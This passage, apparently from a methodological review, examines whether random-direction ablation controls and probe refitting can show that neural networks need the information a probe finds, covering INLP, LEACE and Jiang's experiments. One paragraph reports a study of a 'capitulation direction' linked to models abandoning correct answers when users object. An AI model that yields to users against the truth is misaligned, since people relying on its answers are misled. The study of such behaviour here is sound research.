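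The random control probably did more damage than INLP because so many directions were removed. INLP needed 779 directions to remove grammatical relations, but BERT has only 768 dimensions. That many random directions span the whole space, so removing them erased everything. The INLP directions seem to have overlapped, which left the model a little information. A fairer control would match the number of dimensions actually removed.

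Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two methods that needed to remove fewer directions, only 12 to 45. Mean Projection removes one direction per class, based on the class averages, and LEACE uses a formula that provably removes all linear information about the property. Mean Projection lowered accuracy to 65–87% and LEACE to 71–90%, while accuracy with the random controls stayed at about 94%.

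These results support the original conclusion that BERT uses the properties. However, 12 to 45 random directions hold only 1.6% to 5.9% of the variance on average, and differences between class averages may hold far more. Removing fewer directions therefore keeps the random control from ruining the model, but the control again changes the model very little.

The number of random draws also matters. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Keeping only three random directions sometimes preserved the original accuracy and sometimes ruined it, so a single random baseline could overstate or understate how much accuracy random directions preserve.

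### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Jiang (2026) argues in *Refit the Probe* that removing a probe's direction usually fails to remove the information, so comparing the damage with that from removing random directions cannot show that the network needs the information.

Jiang trained small networks on three tasks: tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of 1s (parity), combining permutations of three objects, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. The networks had four layers and 128 dimensions, and included transformers, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running state instead of using attention), and two older recurrent designs, LSTM and GRU. Jiang also fine-tuned pretrained Mamba and Pythia models.

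In the main significance tests, Jiang removed a probe's direction from transformers and Mamba models trained on parity or brackets. Jiang compared each direction with 500 random ones, which makes the smallest possible p-value 1/501, or about 0.002, and with 200 directions chosen to have similar variance, which makes it 1/201, or about 0.005. After Holm's correction across all eight tests, every p-value was at most 0.02.

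| Task and network | Drop after removing the probe's direction | Average drop after removing a variance-matched direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba | 19% | 0.0003% |
| Parity, transformer | 32% | None |
| Brackets, Mamba | 69% | 0.003% |
| Brackets, transformer | 64% | 0.0001% |

The controls may not match the probe directions closely in variance. Jiang picked the 200 closest matches from 10,000 random candidates and widened the matching range if too few qualified. Most probe directions had tens of times the variance of a typical random direction. If the candidates were isotropic, very few could come close to that, even if all the variance lay along one direction. Some of the controls therefore probably removed much less variance than the probe's direction did.

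Jiang's main objection would apply even if the controls were perfectly matched. A new probe that Jiang trained on the ablated activations was as accurate as the original. Accuracy was 1.000 before and after ablation for the bracket transformer, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on parity. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's after one direction was removed.

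Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first coordinate. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y perfectly. Performance collapses if the rest of the network reads the first coordinate and stays the same if it reads the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs y, because y was available in both cases.

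### Removing successive directions

Jiang then used INLP to remove up to 100 directions from the small networks and compared the loss in accuracy with the loss from removing random subspaces of the same size. The losses below are shares of the network's accuracy above chance.

| Task and network | Loss after 32 directions: targeted / random | Loss at the end: targeted / random | New probe's accuracy at the end (chance) |
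|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, transformer | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.93 / 0.59 | 0.31 (0.09) |
| Brackets, Mamba | 0.56 / 0.03 | 0.70 / 0.31 | 0.45 (0.09) |
| Parity, transformer | 0.52 / 0.00 | 0.95 / 0.00 | 0.66 (0.50) |
| Parity, Mamba | 0.37 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.00 | 0.51 (0.50) |
| Parity, LSTM | 0.45 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.00 | 0.86 (0.50) |
| Permutations, transformer | 0.49 / 0.00 | 0.97 / 0.04 | 0.19 (0.17) |

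On brackets, removing random directions does little harm up to about 32 directions but becomes destructive beyond that, so the comparison at 32 is the fairer one. On parity, removing 100 of the 128 dimensions at random does almost no harm. Removing k random dimensions out of d leaves an average of (d − k)/d of any direction's squared length, which is 22% here. The signal is weaker but still readable, which may be enough to tell odd from even but not to distinguish 11 levels of nesting. Targeted removal takes out the whole signal along each chosen direction.

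Jiang concludes that this reverses the earlier result, because single directions had seemed unimportant for parity and permutations, while the larger subspaces clearly mattered. The size of the reversal is uncertain because the single-direction losses for these tasks are 0% to 4.9% in the main text, but 19% and 32% for parity in the appendix.

In many cases, the subspace results also fail to show necessity. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and network, the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions before new probes fell to chance. The LSTM lost almost all its accuracy on parity, while a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. By Jiang's argument, that loss shows that the network depends on a particular format, since the information was still there. The random subspaces matched the targeted ones in size but not in variance.

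The erasure did succeed in one Mamba network trained on parity. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514, close to chance, but the network performed as well as before. Information that no linear probe can find may still be available to the network in a nonlinear form.

Jiang removed up to 256 of 768 dimensions from the pretrained models. On parity, Pythia lost 71% of its accuracy above chance and Mamba lost 89%, compared with 2% and 1% when random subspaces were removed. Only 4 of the 16 pretrained runs fell to chance within the 256-dimension limit.

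### What a random-ablation control can support

If removing a direction does more damage than removing any one of many random directions of equal variance, the trained network is unusually sensitive to that direction. This comparison does not show what the direction represents, since one direction can carry several features.

Checking where the damage occurs can help distinguish the effect of removing a feature from the effect of removing a high-variance subspace. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) studied how a language model tracks the length of a line of text. Removing the subspace that represents the character count did much more damage when the next token was a line break than when it was not, which high variance alone would not predict. The paper still warns that a subspace may represent more than one feature.

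Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction linked to models abandoning correct answers when a user objects, and used a direction that had failed their validation test as a control. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the direction passed the test, removing it cut such reversals by 4.8 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a direction built the same way had failed, removing it cut them by 2.1 points, which was not significant. The difference of 2.7 points is only about one standard error, so the comparison does not show that validated directions work better. Removing random directions of equal variance from the larger model would have been a more direct control.

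Finding that removing a direction has a larger effect than removing random directions also doesn't show that a concept is stored in only one place. In Henry's tests on Qwen2.5-7B, removing a concept's directions at several layers usually reduced the concept's separation more than removing the best single direction, but this never happened in Pythia-6.9B or GPT-2 XL. Elazar and colleagues found that when they removed broad part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it. The later layers could have rebuilt it from other information.

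Showing that a network needs some information requires evidence that the ablation removed it, which means at least training a new probe on the ablated activations. If the new probe still recovers the information, a large drop in the network's performance shows only that the network is sensitive to removing that direction, and a drop no larger than the one from removing a random direction does not show that the network ignores the information.
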